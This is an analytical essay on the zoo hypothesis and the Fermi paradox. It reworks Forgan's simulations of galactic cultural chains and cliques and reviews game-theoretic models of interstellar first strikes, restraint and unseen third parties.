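Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, objected that a head start in time means little without considering distance. He asked whether civilizations could pass a rule along in a "chain of culture", each one teaching the next to arise. For each consecutive pair he calculated

H = c²(Δt)² − d²

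where c is the speed of light, Δt is the time between the two civilizations' arrivals, and d is the distance between them. An arrival here means the point at which a civilization can first receive interstellar messages. If H is positive, a signal from the earlier civilization can reach the later one's planet before that point, so the newcomer can grow up knowing the rule. If H is negative, the newcomer will already have had time to form its own customs, and Forgan counts the chain as broken.

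Forgan's five toy models put between 100 and 10,000 civilizations at random places in a ring 7 to 9 kiloparsecs from the center of the Galaxy. Their arrival times followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 650 to 1,500 million years. He also used 30 runs of a more realistic simulation that generated stars, planets and biospheres, with either strict or looser conditions for complex life.

Forgan reported that in all five toy models H varied between positive and negative values and averaged close to zero. In the realistic simulation with strict conditions, which produced few civilizations, the chain broke at least once in every run. With looser conditions and a more crowded Galaxy, H was almost never much above zero. He concluded that no culture would dominate the whole Galaxy unless an early civilization lasted long enough to repair the breaks.

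The reported sizes of H are hard to reconcile with the speed of light. No two points in the ring are more than 18 kiloparsecs apart, so H can never fall below −324. But light travels about 307 kiloparsecs in a million years, so a gap that long between arrivals makes the positive term about 94,000. H should therefore be large and positive most of the time and occasionally dip slightly below zero.

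Forgan also takes an H of about 2,000 to mean that one civilization can signal for some 50 million years before the next can listen. The square root of 2,000 is about 45 kiloparsecs, which light covers in about 150,000 years. His figure is about 300 times too long, probably because he made a mistake in converting units.

Reworking one of the toy models gives a better estimate of how often links in the chain fail. With 10,000 civilizations and a spread of 1,500 million years, arrivals at the peak of the curve are on average 0.38 million years apart. Two random points in the ring are on average about 10 kiloparsecs apart, a distance light covers in 33,000 years. A link fails if the gap between arrivals is shorter than this travel time. For random arrivals at the peak rate, the probability of failure is 1 − e^(−0.033/0.38), or roughly 8%. Gaps are longer away from the peak, so about 6% of links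 fail across the whole chain.

The same calculation for all five toy models, with every pair 10 kiloparsecs apart, gives:

| Civilizations | Spread of arrival times (million years) | Average gap at the peak (million years) | Links that fail at the peak | Expected breaks in the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,500 | 38 | 0.09% | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 3.8 | 0.9% | 6 |
| 10,000 | 1,500 | 0.38 | 8% | 590 |
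| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 12% | 870 |
| 10,000 | 650 | 0.16 | 18% | 1,300 |

Forgan's main conclusion is still correct when there are 1,000 civilizations or more. With six breaks expected, the chance of an unbroken chain is about 0.2%. But with 100 civilizations, the chain would be unbroken about 94% of the time, contrary to what he reported.

His result for realistic but sparsely populated galaxies is doubtful for the same reason. A break there would require two distant civilizations to arise within tens of thousands of years of each other, but gaps between arrivals were as long as 300 million years. The result for crowded galaxies is more reliable because typical gaps were under a million years.

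A break in the chain also matters less than it might seem, because a newcomer that misses its immediate predecessor's signal may still hear from an older civilization. It needs some civilization to have broadcast at the right time, and H does not measure this. A civilization that broadcasts for 1,000 years and then dies leaves a shell of signals 1,000 light-years thick, which takes 1,000 years to pass any given planet. If the next civilization arises there 380,000 years later, it will hear nothing, although H is positive. With the speed of light corrected, the short lives of civilizations become a bigger obstacle to a shared rule than the distances between them.

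### One club or many cliques

Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, gave each civilization a lifetime and counted how many separate groups would form. The procedure was:

1. Sort the civilizations by arrival time and make the earliest one the leader of a group.
2. Compare every other civilization with this leader. It joins the group if the leader's signal could have reached it before it arose, and if the two could communicate before either died out.
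3. Make the earliest civilization left over the leader of a new group, and repeat until every civilization belongs to one.

This can produce a single group, or galactic club, or it can produce several groups, which Forgan calls cliques. He ran the procedure 30 times for each combination of settings, this time with civilizations between 6 and 10 kiloparsecs from the galactic center.

In the simulations, when civilizations lasted 100,000 years on average and their arrival times had a spread of 100 million years, each civilization formed its own group until there were more than about 300 in total. With a spread of only 1 million years and more than 1,000 civilizations, the number of groups fell to about three. A wide spread gives the first civilization the long head start that Hair wanted, but most civilizations then never overlap. Forgan found that a club is most likely if civilizations arise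 at almost the same time, but thought this improbable. Gamma-ray bursts might cause this by resetting the development of life on many planets at once, but each would affect a region only a few kiloparsecs across.

Forgan's paper gives inconsistent figures for how long civilizations must last to form one club. With 500 civilizations, he reports that the average lifetime must exceed about 250,000 years. But the abstract says several million years, and the conclusions say much longer than one million.

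The longer figures fit the procedure better. Among 500 arrival times drawn from a bell curve, the first and last are typically about six standard deviations apart, which is about 6 million years even for the narrowest spread tested. The first civilization would have to survive nearly that long for its signals to reach the last one, so 250,000 years is at best a minimum.

Forgan also concluded that one ancient, long-lived civilization could not unite the Galaxy. But his test gave civilizations short average lifetimes with wide variation, so the long-lived one did not necessarily arise first. If the first civilization survived for the whole period, its signals could reach every civilization that arose more than about 65,000 years after it. Hair's idea therefore remains physically possible, but it assumes a civilization that lasts for hundreds of millions or billions of years and never changes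 its policy.

Even then, the simulations show only which civilizations could have heard of the rule, not whether they would accept it. Forgan notes that a clique's norms may also change as new members join, and that a clique that favors treaties may later abandon them. Cliques that meet might negotiate a common rule, or a dominant one might impose its rule on the others. He thought that if a galaxy-wide zoo exists, someone has most likely imposed it, perhaps against the wishes of other civilizations. Fogg's interdict hypothesis avoids this problem only because he assumes that civilizations had already mixed and made peace before the Solar System formed.

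Earth might instead lie in the territory of a single clique that believes in non-contact. But Forgan points out that a neighboring clique could break the ban just by sending a radio message from outside.

### Hearing a rule without being able to discuss it

Negotiating a rule takes longer than announcing it, because messages have to travel in both directions. *Spacetime Contactability in Galactic Civilization Networks* (Tsumura, 2026) models this difference. Each civilization in the model transmits and listens for the same limited time. One can hear another if a signal arrives while it is listening, even if the sender has died. It can receive a reply only if the distance between them is less than half of what light covers in a civilization's lifetime and their lifetimes overlap enough.

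Tsumura sets an upper limit on how crowded the Galaxy could be by assuming that humans have searched perfectly and found nothing. Real searches fall far short of this, so the result is only a benchmark. Under this assumption, a civilization hears at most 5.5 others on average over its lifetime. But if civilizations can detect signals from at least as far away as light travels in their lifetime, each can complete an exchange with fewer than one other on average. Many civilizations might then learn a rule from a predecessor that no longer exists. They could not ask it what the rule meant or report a violation to it, and it could not punish them for breaking the rule.

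A club of civilizations might also exist without extending to Earth. *The contact frontier in Galactic civilization networks* (2026) models how stars thin out away from the galactic center. In its reference case, a civilization at the Sun's distance from the center, 8.2 kiloparsecs, has on average one other within communication range, but a large connected network extends only to 4.3 kiloparsecs. Members of such a network could agree on a rule and still have no way to bind civilizations near the Sun to it.

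### A region with only one keeper

The zoo hypothesis may not require every civilization in the Galaxy to agree. In *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes*, the mathematician Martin Barlow argued that Earth may lie in a zone that one civilization controls alone. He imagined machines that mine asteroids and moons, build factories, and send copies of themselves to other stars at 1% of the speed of light. They could explore the Galaxy in about 10 million years.

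Whether a single civilization gains control depends on how often civilizations arise and how long they or their probes last. If new ones arise more than 10 million years apart and each lasts longer than the interval, the first can explore the Galaxy before it has a rival. It would then know of all later civilizations and could control their growth. If civilizations arise more often but last long enough, the probes of several together cover the Galaxy. By Barlow's formula, civilizations that arise a million years apart would need to last about 4.6 million years for this to happen. They might fight, mingle or agree on borders. If they agreed on borders, only the civilization whose territory included Earth would have to leave it alone.

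A keeper with probes already in place would have an advantage over intruders. An arriving probe has to slow down from 1% of the speed of light, which takes so much energy that the keeper would probably notice. The probe would also arrive with little fuel, so the keeper could quarantine or disable it. This makes non-appropriation much easier to enforce than in a Galaxy where compliance is voluntary. It helps less with non-contact and concealment, because a civilization across the border could still send a radio message to Earth.

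Having a single keeper resolves only half of Hart's objection. Other civilizations no longer have to agree, but the keeper and its machines still have to maintain the same policy for billions of years. Barlow thought copying errors would be manageable. Exploring the Galaxy would take about 1,000 generations of probes and some 400 billion factories, far fewer than the roughly 10^16 cell divisions in a human lifetime. Designers could also limit the number of copies and send revised instructions from star to star.

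But these safeguards depend on the home civilization surviving. In his scheme, the nearest probes send a query home every century about whether to continue, and if no positive answer comes for 1,000 years, the network stops building new probes. A network that is easy to shut down would not guard Earth for long after its builders died, but one that kept running without them could also keep enforcing a mistake.

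*Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) reports a simulation in which a dominant civilization left a small one alive, which suggests that a weaker civilization might survive without anyone intending to protect it. A civilization could fill the simulated galaxy only if each colony founded at least three more, and even then large areas often emptied again because only the most suitable planets remained inhabited. The paper treats the small survivor as support for the zoo hypothesis, but it better supports indifference, Ball's category 5, because the dominant civilization followed no rule about other species. Pockets that a dominant civilization leaves unoccupied might explain why nobody took Earth, but not why nobody has made contact.

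### Machines that merge

De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, proposes a different way around the need for agreement. His simulation drew random values for the terms of the Drake equation, with an extra step for civilizations that go on to build an artificial intelligence able to communicate between stars. In the base case, artificial intelligence dominated the Milky Way in 48.2% of runs, biological intelligence dominated in 15.7%, and neither was present in 36.1%. He counted a galaxy as dominated by artificial intelligence whenever it contained any, because he assumed machines would spread much faster than the species that built them.

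He then argued that two artificial intelligences that met would each want to absorb the other's intelligence, and so would merge. A network of merged minds would have no rogue member to break the rule. It would probably ignore humans, who would be neither a threat nor a resource, and its efficient communications would reveal little. It might also leave humans alone deliberately, hoping they would build an artificial intelligence with useful new algorithms.

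De Visscher assumes the merger, and the simulation does not test it. He thought merging would have far greater advantages than any other strategy, but a machine trying to survive with its goals intact might refuse to merge with one that has different goals. He also assumes that no dissent will arise inside the network, and he describes no way of suppressing it. Messages between parts of a merged mind on opposite sides of the Galaxy would take tens of thousands of years to arrive. These delays, which also break Forgan's chain of culture, could split the mind, because its parts could learn different things and reach different decisions while they waited.

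### One digital agent or many

A digital civilization that began on Earth would not have this problem at first. Light travels halfway around the planet in less than a tenth of a second and from the Sun to Neptune in about four hours. The civilization's members could negotiate a rule about humans, watch one another and respond quickly to a violation. The distances in Forgan's models therefore give no reason to doubt that such a civilization could maintain a human reserve.

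The reserve could also survive some disobedience. One message is enough to end concealment, but non-appropriation can survive an agent seizing a mine from humans if others make it give the mine back. Suppose that 500 digital agents each have a 99% chance of respecting the reserve. If their choices are independent, about five will not respect it. There is only a 0.7% chance that all 500 will, but more than 490 almost certainly will, and they could oppose the rest. If the 500 are copies that always decide alike, there is a 99% chance that all of them respect the reserve and a 1% chance that none do, leaving nobody to defend it. A single agent in control of everything presents the same risk.

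Many independent agents would therefore be safer for humans than one, provided that those who respect the reserve also defend it. But an agent might leave humans alone and still be unwilling to fight another agent to protect them, or a single defector might be able to kill everyone before the others reacted. In either case, the reserve would again survive only if every agent complied, and humans would be safer with one agent than with 500 that were each just as trustworthy.

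Control by one agent would not guarantee that the rule lasted, because the agent could change its mind. Software can store a goal and check copies for errors far more reliably than a culture can hand down a custom, but an agent that can rewrite itself could also rewrite the goal. If the agent spread to other stars, its distant parts would have time to develop their own policies, so humans might eventually depend on many agents.

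## Game-theoretic models of striking, making contact or doing neither

A civilization that has heard a rule of restraint may still break it if it would gain by doing so. Game theory studies choices like this, where the best option for each side depends on what the others do. A model consists of the players, the choices open to each, and their payoffs, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for each player. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, and according to the best-known argument of this kind about extraterrestrials, civilizations will hide from or kill one another.

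### The dark forest argument

Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) compares the universe to a forest full of armed hunters, each moving silently because any other might shoot. A character in the novel derives this from a few assumptions, roughly as follows:

1. Every civilization puts its own survival first.
2. Civilizations keep expanding, but the amount of matter is fixed, so their interests will eventually conflict.
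3. Two civilizations that discover each other cannot tell whether the other is peaceful, or whether the other believes that they are. Liu calls this the chain of suspicion.
4. A backward civilization may overtake an advanced one in less time than it takes to travel between them. Liu calls this a technological explosion.
5. The safest course is therefore to destroy any civilization one finds, and to hide from the rest.

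This argument doesn't require any civilization to be malicious. Matt Williams of Universe Today, quoted in Mind Matters (2021), notes that even benevolent civilizations might attack before finding out whether the other side is hostile.

But the conclusion needs two more premises. The strike must be likely to succeed, because a failed strike creates the enemy it was meant to prevent. It must also go unnoticed by anyone else who might object, because a strike reveals the attacker's location to those who see it.

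The argument also combines two of the three causes of quarrel that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes distinguished in *Leviathan* (1651): competition, diffidence (by which he meant distrust) and glory. Liu's point about matter concerns competition, while the chain of suspicion and the technological explosion concern distrust. Hobbes thought that only a common power could keep people from fighting for these reasons. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) discusses the philosopher Émile Torres's argument that nobody could create such a power between the stars, so a colonized galaxy would fall into a war of all against all, but it also points out that social norms and informal hierarchies sometimes keep the peace in small stateless societies. A galactic club would have to rely on either a common power or such norms and hierarchies, and the delays that Forgan and Tsumura modeled would hamper both.

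### The Hobbesian trap

Suppose two civilizations, A and B, have found each other. Each must decide whether to strike or hold back without knowing what the other will do. The table below shows illustrative payoffs, with A's first in each cell and B's second.

| | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A strikes** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Peace is an equilibrium, because a civilization that struck a peaceful neighbor would get 8 instead of 10. War is an equilibrium too, because a civilization that held back against an attacker would get 0 instead of 4. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p to A and striking is worth 8p + 4(1 − p). A does better to hold back only if p is above two-thirds. If p is one-half, A does better to strike, which is why game theorists would call war the risk-dominant equilibrium here. Players who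 both prefer peace but fight out of fear are in a Hobbesian trap.

The same numbers illustrate the chain of suspicion. A may be 90% sure that B wants peace, but even a peaceful B will hold back only if it trusts A, and A may put the chance of that at only 70%. A then estimates the probability that B holds back at 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, so it strikes a neighbor that it believes to be peaceful.

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) argue in *A Game of Stars* that two civilizations light-years apart could not reassure each other by talking, because neither could learn the other's language. On an influential view in the philosophy of language, words get their meaning from their use in a context. Someone can learn an unknown language from scratch only by interacting with its speakers and seeing what they do when they say things. Signals between the stars arrive without that context, and replies take too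 long to supply it.

Dam (2026) recounts in *First Attack, Final Offensive* that Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis start with a game between the United States and the Soviet Union in which war is the risk-dominant equilibrium. They then use a verbal argument to apply the game to first contact. They do not advise humans to attack first, which they say might be premature, but they conclude that spreading the location of another civilization would be dangerous.

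The argument about language applies best to two civilizations that know each other only by radio. A zookeeper that had long been watching people would have all the context it needed to understand them, so it would have less reason to fear them than the two-player game suggests. Humans would still not understand the keeper and would have just as much reason to fear it as in the game.

The philosopher Steven Firth objects that the trap assumes players who put safety first. According to Koberlein's *Place Your Bets* (2023), Firth thinks that a civilization able to cross interstellar space must have learned to cooperate and overcome serious problems at home, and that both sides would see how much they could gain from exchanging knowledge. In the table, this would mean that p is well above two-thirds. But cooperation within a species is weak evidence of how it treats others, since humans cooperated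 very effectively to hunt whales.

Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, used a simulation to test the role of trust. Two civilizations grow in technology at different rates, and at each step one of them, picked at random, may attack, hide or do nothing. An attack on a weaker civilization within range always succeeds. It sends the target back to the start of its development and reduces the target's payoff by 1 unit. Kuusela and Roy varied how much the attacker gained or lost by attacking, which they interpret mainly as a moral cost.

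When attacking brought a small reward, about half of all actions were attacks, nearly all by the stronger civilization. With neither reward nor penalty, about a quarter were attacks. With a moral penalty, attacks became rare. Kuusela and Roy then made the stronger civilization expect the weaker one to overtake it. If attacking carried no penalty, the stronger one always attacked. It never attacked if both disliked attacking, it knew this, and it reasoned about how its rival would choose. But if it thought there was a 50% chance that its rival didn't dislike attacking, it attacked in up to 23% of runs. The margin of error was almost 25 percentage points, so the simulation shows that doubt about a rival's motives can lead to attacks again but gives little idea of how often.

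### Retaliation and witnesses

*MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) uses the Cold War to argue for the opposite conclusion. In 1954 a study group of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke a war before the Soviet Union had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the United States. The reasoning was much like Liu's. The United States did not carry out the plan, and Korhonen thinks fear of retaliation was a major reason, since some Soviet warheads would have got through any defense.

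He argues that retaliation would be even harder to prevent between stars. If a million civilizations were spread evenly through the Galaxy, neighbors would be about 200 light-years apart. Light from the target would take 200 years to reach an attacker, and the attacker's weapons would take at least as long to travel back, so its information would be at least 400 years old when they arrived. Humans went from sailing ships to spacecraft in less time. The victim might also have habitats that the attacker had missed, and it could retaliate with a small weapon. A 1,000-kilogram probe moving at half the speed of light carries the energy of 3.3 billion tons of TNT, about half that of the world's nuclear arsenal.

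Even a small number of survivors could be dangerous in the long run. If 5,000 people survived and their numbers grew by 1% a year, they would reach 7 billion in about 1,400 years. Korhonen calculates a little over 700 years, but that would require growth of 2%. Either period is short compared with how long the attacker hoped to be safe.

Finally, an unprovoked attack would show any witnesses that the attacker is dangerous, and they might destroy it as a precaution even if they cared nothing about the victim. Witnesses could include colonies of the victim's species or of the attacker's own. An attacker would also have to consider that its target might be a decoy built by a stronger civilization to draw out hostile ones.

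Korhonen combines these problems in one formula:

P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no witness)

The terms on the right are the probabilities that the attacker identifies every important target, hits them hard enough, permanently ends the victim's ability to retaliate, and faces no witness able and willing to act against it. If the attacker is 95% sure of each, the probability of punishment is 18.5%, and at 90% it is 34%. To get it below 1%, the attacker would need to be about 99.75% sure of each.

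The formula probably overstates the danger, because it assumes every failure leads to punishment. Korhonen acknowledges that survivors might be unable to retaliate or afraid to draw more attention. The formula also leaves out the risk of doing nothing. A civilization that saw an 18.5% chance of punishment if it struck, and a 30% chance that its neighbor would destroy it if it waited, would still strike. Korhonen's argument is therefore strongest against attacks on civilizations that pose only a possible future threat.

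### What one neighbor would suggest

Six years after co-writing the paper on the Hobbesian trap, Jebari argued for a way out of it. *Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024) argues that if humans observed a civilization nearby, there would probably be many others they had not observed.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that civilizations are either rare, averaging 0.001 within 100 light-years of a typical star, or common, averaging one, and that astronomers are 99% sure they are rare. The astronomers then find one within 100 light-years. The chance of there being any to find was about 0.1% if civilizations are rare and about 63% if they are common. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are common rises from 1% to about 86%. If they are common, there would be about 125 within 500 light-years.

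If many civilizations had long lived near one another and struck whenever they could, we would be surprised to find one broadcasting and another listening. Jebari and Asker infer that some mechanism keeps civilizations from attacking. If both sides reasoned this way, each would think the other unlikely to attack, and neither would need to strike first. In the illustrative table, this would require each side to be more than two-thirds sure that the mechanism worked.

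However, survival is weaker evidence of such a mechanism than it seems, because civilizations that others have destroyed cannot draw the inference. A newly audible civilization may also be alive only because its signals have not yet reached anyone hostile. Jebari and Asker do not specify the mechanism, which could be a treaty, fear of witnesses or simply the difficulty of interstellar war. The difference matters because a treaty might forbid taking a weak species' planet, while the difficulty of war protects only those who can fight. Their argument also starts from the discovery of a neighbor, and until someone finds one, it gives no reason to think that there are many.

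### Players nobody has detected

Dam, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, asks what a civilization can conclude about striking when it does not know what other civilizations exist. He calls the list of players closed if everyone able to act is on it, and open if no player can know that the list is complete.

Dam examined sixteen treatments of the decision to strike first, nine about civilizations in space and seven from the general theory of conflict. Ten assume a closed list of players throughout. These include all seven from conflict theory, as well as the models by Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis and by Kuusela and Roy. The other six allow for unseen players, but only in games where strikes and replies arrive instantly, in simulations, or in informal arguments such as Korhonen's. Dam did not select the sixteen by a rule, so the count is not an estimate for the whole literature. In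 this sample, though, the formal results pointing to a first strike usually leave out the unseen witnesses that worried Korhonen.

In Dam's own model a civilization has located a neighbor and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. It wants to survive for as many steps of time as possible. One of these courses will be best if no unseen agent acts. Dam asks how likely it can be that one does act before that course might stop being the best. An unseen agent acts if it attacks the civilization, helps it, or strikes the neighbor. If w is the probability of this, the original answer holds for certain only while

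w ≤ m / (m + a(n − 1))

Here a is the civilization's chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks it, and n is the number of steps after the first. If no unseen agent acts, m is how many more steps the civilization expects to survive by taking the best course instead of the alternative.

The formula assumes the worst case, in which unseen agents attack the civilization because it took the course that seemed best, and would have kept it alive if it had taken the alternative. With probability 1 − w the civilization gains m, and with probability w it may lose almost a(n − 1) steps this way. The choice is safe only if (1 − w)m is at least wa(n − 1), which rearranges to the formula.

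Dam works through the case most favorable to striking, in which the neighbor is known to attack at every step after the first. The civilization has a 90% chance of surviving a step without an attack, its strike has a 90% chance of destroying the neighbor, and the neighbor's attack has a 99% chance of destroying it. Over two later steps, striking gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.73 = 2.63 expected steps of survival, and doing neither gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.01 = 1.91. The margin m is 0.722 before rounding and a(n − 1) is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.722/1.622, or 0.445. Striking is therefore the better choice if the civilization thinks an unseen agent has at most a 44.5% chance of acting, whatever else it believes.

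The threshold falls as the civilization looks further ahead:

| Steps after the first | Threshold if unseen agents may help or harm | Threshold if they may only harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The fall comes entirely from the possibility of help. Without it, as the last column shows, a longer horizon hardly changes the threshold. With a 10% risk of dying at every step, even a civilization that has destroyed its enemy can expect only a few more steps, so m levels off at about 7.3. But an unseen helper might make survival at each step almost certain, which could be worth nearly 180 over 200 steps.

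Distance makes the original answer more secure, because a distant unseen agent cannot respond quickly. Over six later steps, the threshold rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if no reply can arrive before the fifth step. But a civilization cannot be sure of such a delay, because it cannot rule out having missed a nearby agent.

Above the threshold in Dam's result, some beliefs about unseen agents favor striking and others favor holding back, so the result is not an argument for peace. A civilization with definite beliefs can still work out which course is better. The same limit applies to advice to hold back if that advice considers only the neighbor.

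Dam also shows that striking a harmless neighbor can make a civilization safer. In one example, a strong hostile civilization has already located the civilization that is deciding whether to strike. Striking would reveal it to a second, weak attacker, which would attack first but have only a 10% chance of destroying it. The strong attacker, which has only one attack to make, would then have slightly less reason to expect its target to still be there and would attack elsewhere. The civilization expects to survive 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes and only 1.97 if it doesn't. This happens only within a narrow range of parameter values, so it is unlikely to be common, but it means that one cannot assume unseen agents always make aggression more dangerous.

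### Why a weak party is a different case

These models mostly concern rivals that are or may become dangerous, whereas the zoo hypothesis concerns a species that its keepers could easily overpower. That species therefore gives them no reason for fear and cannot deter them. Competition remains among Hobbes's motives, so the outcome depends on whether the keepers want something the weaker party has.

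Korhonen considers this case only briefly. He argues that destroying a victim that can never be a threat does not make the attacker any safer, but this doesn't give the attacker a reason to leave the planet unoccupied. He adds that a civilization able to live in space would gain little from one more planet and could profit from trade instead. By the economic principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But the principle only compares trade with no trade, and a strong civilization might gain more by taking the land and using it than by trading with the inhabitants.

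A species' weakness may also be temporary. If Liu is right about technological explosions, a keeper that waits too long could face the situation Kuusela and Roy simulate, with a rival about to overtake it. A keeper close enough to watch could do something other than strike or wait, such as disable the weaker species' weapons or prevent it from leaving its planet. The models omit these options, which would give up non-contact but could preserve non-appropriation. A digital civilization that still feared humans might leave them a reserve on similar terms.

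Having several strong parties might protect a weak one by accident. In a truel, a duel among three players, the weakest often has the best chance of surviving because the two stronger ones shoot at each other. But *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* describes an equilibrium in which the strongest player does best, which exists when both stronger players move before the weakest. Even when the weakest player has the best chance, it is safe only while the others are fighting each other. The weakest player in a truel also has nothing the others want to take, whereas an inhabited planet might be worth seizing during a war.

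### Silence from fear

The dark forest and zoo hypotheses both predict that humans will hear nothing from other civilizations. In a dark forest, civilizations hide from anyone who might be stronger, whereas zookeepers hide from a weaker species, either for its benefit or to avoid disturbing what they are studying.

A galaxy could be silent even if no civilization hunted others or had decided to protect them. de Vladar models the search for extraterrestrials as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Suppose that hearing from another civilization is worth 3 and that broadcasting uses up 1 in energy or risk. If both broadcast, each gets 2. But each can save the 1 by only listening, whether or not the other broadcasts, so both only listen, hear nothing and get 0.

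Fear explains why a civilization would hide, and perhaps why it would avoid contact, better than it explains why none has taken Earth. A frightened civilization that found a planet of microbes would have no reason to spare it if it could settle there quietly. The survival of life on Earth also fits poorly with a policy of striking potential rivals. Korhonen points out that an ancient hostile civilization would have had time to place automated sentinels in most star systems, and that waiting for a species to develop technology before attacking would be a poor strategy. Earth's air has been rich in oxygen, a possible sign of life to distant astronomers, for hundreds of millions of years. This suggests that either no dangerous civilization was close enough to notice or any that noticed chose not to strike.

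Fear can lead a civilization to leave a planet alone in one case, when taking it would reveal the civilization to others. Chao Yu came close to this argument in 2015, in another treatment that Dam examined. Yu extended Liu's image by warning that a hunter who shoots a child may attract more dangerous hunters, and concluded that it is safest to stay hidden and leave the child alone.

### When fear of a third party makes restraint pay

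Yu's warning leads to a simple model for a weak party. A strong civilization can take the weak one's territory, which would be worth g to it. The weak party cannot resist. But there may be an unseen third party, an agent that the strong civilization has not detected and that may punish or reward what it does. If taking the territory brings a punishment with probability q, and the punishment costs L, then taking is worth g − qL on average and restraint is worth 0. Restraint pays when

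qL > g

The probability q includes only punishment that the taking would cause. If a hostile neighbor would attack anyway, its attack is not a reason for restraint.

Suppose the strong civilization owns 1,000 star systems and could take one more, so g = 1. If it would lose everything it owns as punishment, L = 1,000 and restraint is the better choice whenever q is above 0.1%. The civilization might think there is a 10% chance that a third party exists, a 50% chance that such a party would notice, a 20% chance that it would object, and a 50% chance that it would then be able and willing to punish. Multiplying these gives q = 0.5% and an expected loss of 5 systems, so the civilization should leave the weak party alone even though it thinks punishment very unlikely. If it would lose only 100 systems, the expected loss would be half a system, and taking the extra system would be the better choice.

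Delay weakens the threat. If the third party is 500 light-years away, no punishment can arrive for 1,000 years, because the news must travel out and the response must travel back. A civilization that values everything 0.1% less for each year of delay would treat the loss of 1,000 systems then as a loss of about 368 today. The expected loss would still be 1.8 systems, enough to restrain it. At 1% a year, the expected loss would be about 0.0002 of a system, and a distant watcher would have no effect.

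The result reverses if third parties may favor taking. A civilization that lived by the dark forest argument might want every potential rival destroyed and punish anyone who sheltered one. Or an aggressive alliance might reward a newcomer that seized territory and shared it. The table adds each possibility to the example, with a probability of 0.5% and a loss or reward of 1,000 systems:

| What unseen third parties may do | Expected value of taking | Expected value of restraint | Better choice |
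|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | Take |
| Punish taking | −4 | 0 | Hold back |
| Punish taking, or punish restraint | −4 | −5 | Take |
| Punish taking, or reward taking | 1 | 0 | Take |

The reversal holds even if a third party that punishes restraint is somewhat less likely than one that punishes taking. With these numbers, a 0.4% chance that someone will punish restraint cancels a 0.5% chance that someone will punish taking, because the value of the territory makes up the difference. Philosophers raise a similar objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. They object that there might equally be a god who rewards disbelief.

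Korhonen's argument about witnesses gives some reason to think that a civilization is more likely to be punished for seizing an inhabited planet than for leaving it alone. Seizing the planet adds to the civilization's power and shows that it will use force against those who have done nothing to it, so a witness that cared only about its own safety could have reason to act against it. Such a witness would usually have less reason to attack a civilization that leaves a weak species alone, because that civilization has shown no such willingness.

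But the witness also has to be roughly as strong as the taker, because a much stronger witness has little to fear and a much weaker one cannot safely punish. The witness may infer little about its own danger from an attack on a species that could not fight back, unless it might one day be equally helpless. And if the protected species might someday overtake everyone, the witness could fear that species more than its keeper and prefer that someone take the planet while it is still easy.

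## What the silence shows and how the hypothesis could be tested

Neither the simulations nor the games can establish that anyone was ever in a position to take Earth. Almost all the evidence on that point is negative. Life here has an unbroken history, and astronomers have found no technology anywhere else. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024) argue in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations down to the zoo hypothesis or nothing?* that either technological civilizations are extremely rare in the Galaxy, or they exist and are deliberately hiding.

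### The argument by elimination

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch sorted the proposed solutions into groups and tried to eliminate all but two. In an article for Big Think, Schulze-Makuch says the idea that interstellar travel is impossible is easy to dismiss. The Voyager and New Horizons spacecraft already move at tens of kilometers per second, fast enough to reach nearby stars, though the trip might take millions of years. Explanations that rely on how civilizations behave, such as destroying themselves or staying at home, face Hart's objection that not all of them would do the same. According to Centauri Dreams, Crawford and Schulze-Makuch also considered models in which whole regions of the Galaxy go unvisited for as long as Earth has existed. They accepted the mathematics but did not find such gaps plausible.

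Most of these rejections depend on a statistical argument. Civilizations presumably vary in their tendency to self-destruct or to colonize, so the more of them there have been, the more will have survived and expanded, yet we see none. Crawford derives a figure of ten billion civilizations from an optimistic version of the Drake equation. If that many have existed, there is an even chance that none ever took Earth only if each had about one chance in 14 billion of doing so. If only ten have existed, each could have had a 7% chance.

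The zoo hypothesis survives the elimination, but with serious weaknesses. In a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams, Crawford and Schulze-Makuch concede that the keepers would have trouble hiding their waste heat, the debris from their spacecraft and the many inhabited planets that a crowded galaxy implies. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) objects more generally that people entertain such hypotheses because they would explain the silence, not because they are plausible in their own right. Whatever keeps civilizations hidden also has to be extremely reliable. The paper notes that the paradox would hardly be smaller if 99% of civilizations destroyed themselves, and the same is true if 99% of them hide.

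### Why the two authors disagree

Crawford leans toward the view that civilizations are rare, partly because he doubts that many of them would all keep one rule. He also explains in *After all of this time searching for aliens* (2024) that he expects technological life to be so transformative that humans should see evidence of it unless it hides. If he is right that civilizations are rare, it is probably because one or more of the four biological steps he lists seldom happen: the origin of life, complex life, intelligence and a technological culture.

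None of these steps has to be nearly impossible. If each had a one in 200 chance, the ten billion civilizations would shrink to about six. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* takes proper account of scientific uncertainty and finds a compatible result, that even before anyone searched the sky for other civilizations, it was not at all unlikely that humans would be alone in the Milky Way.

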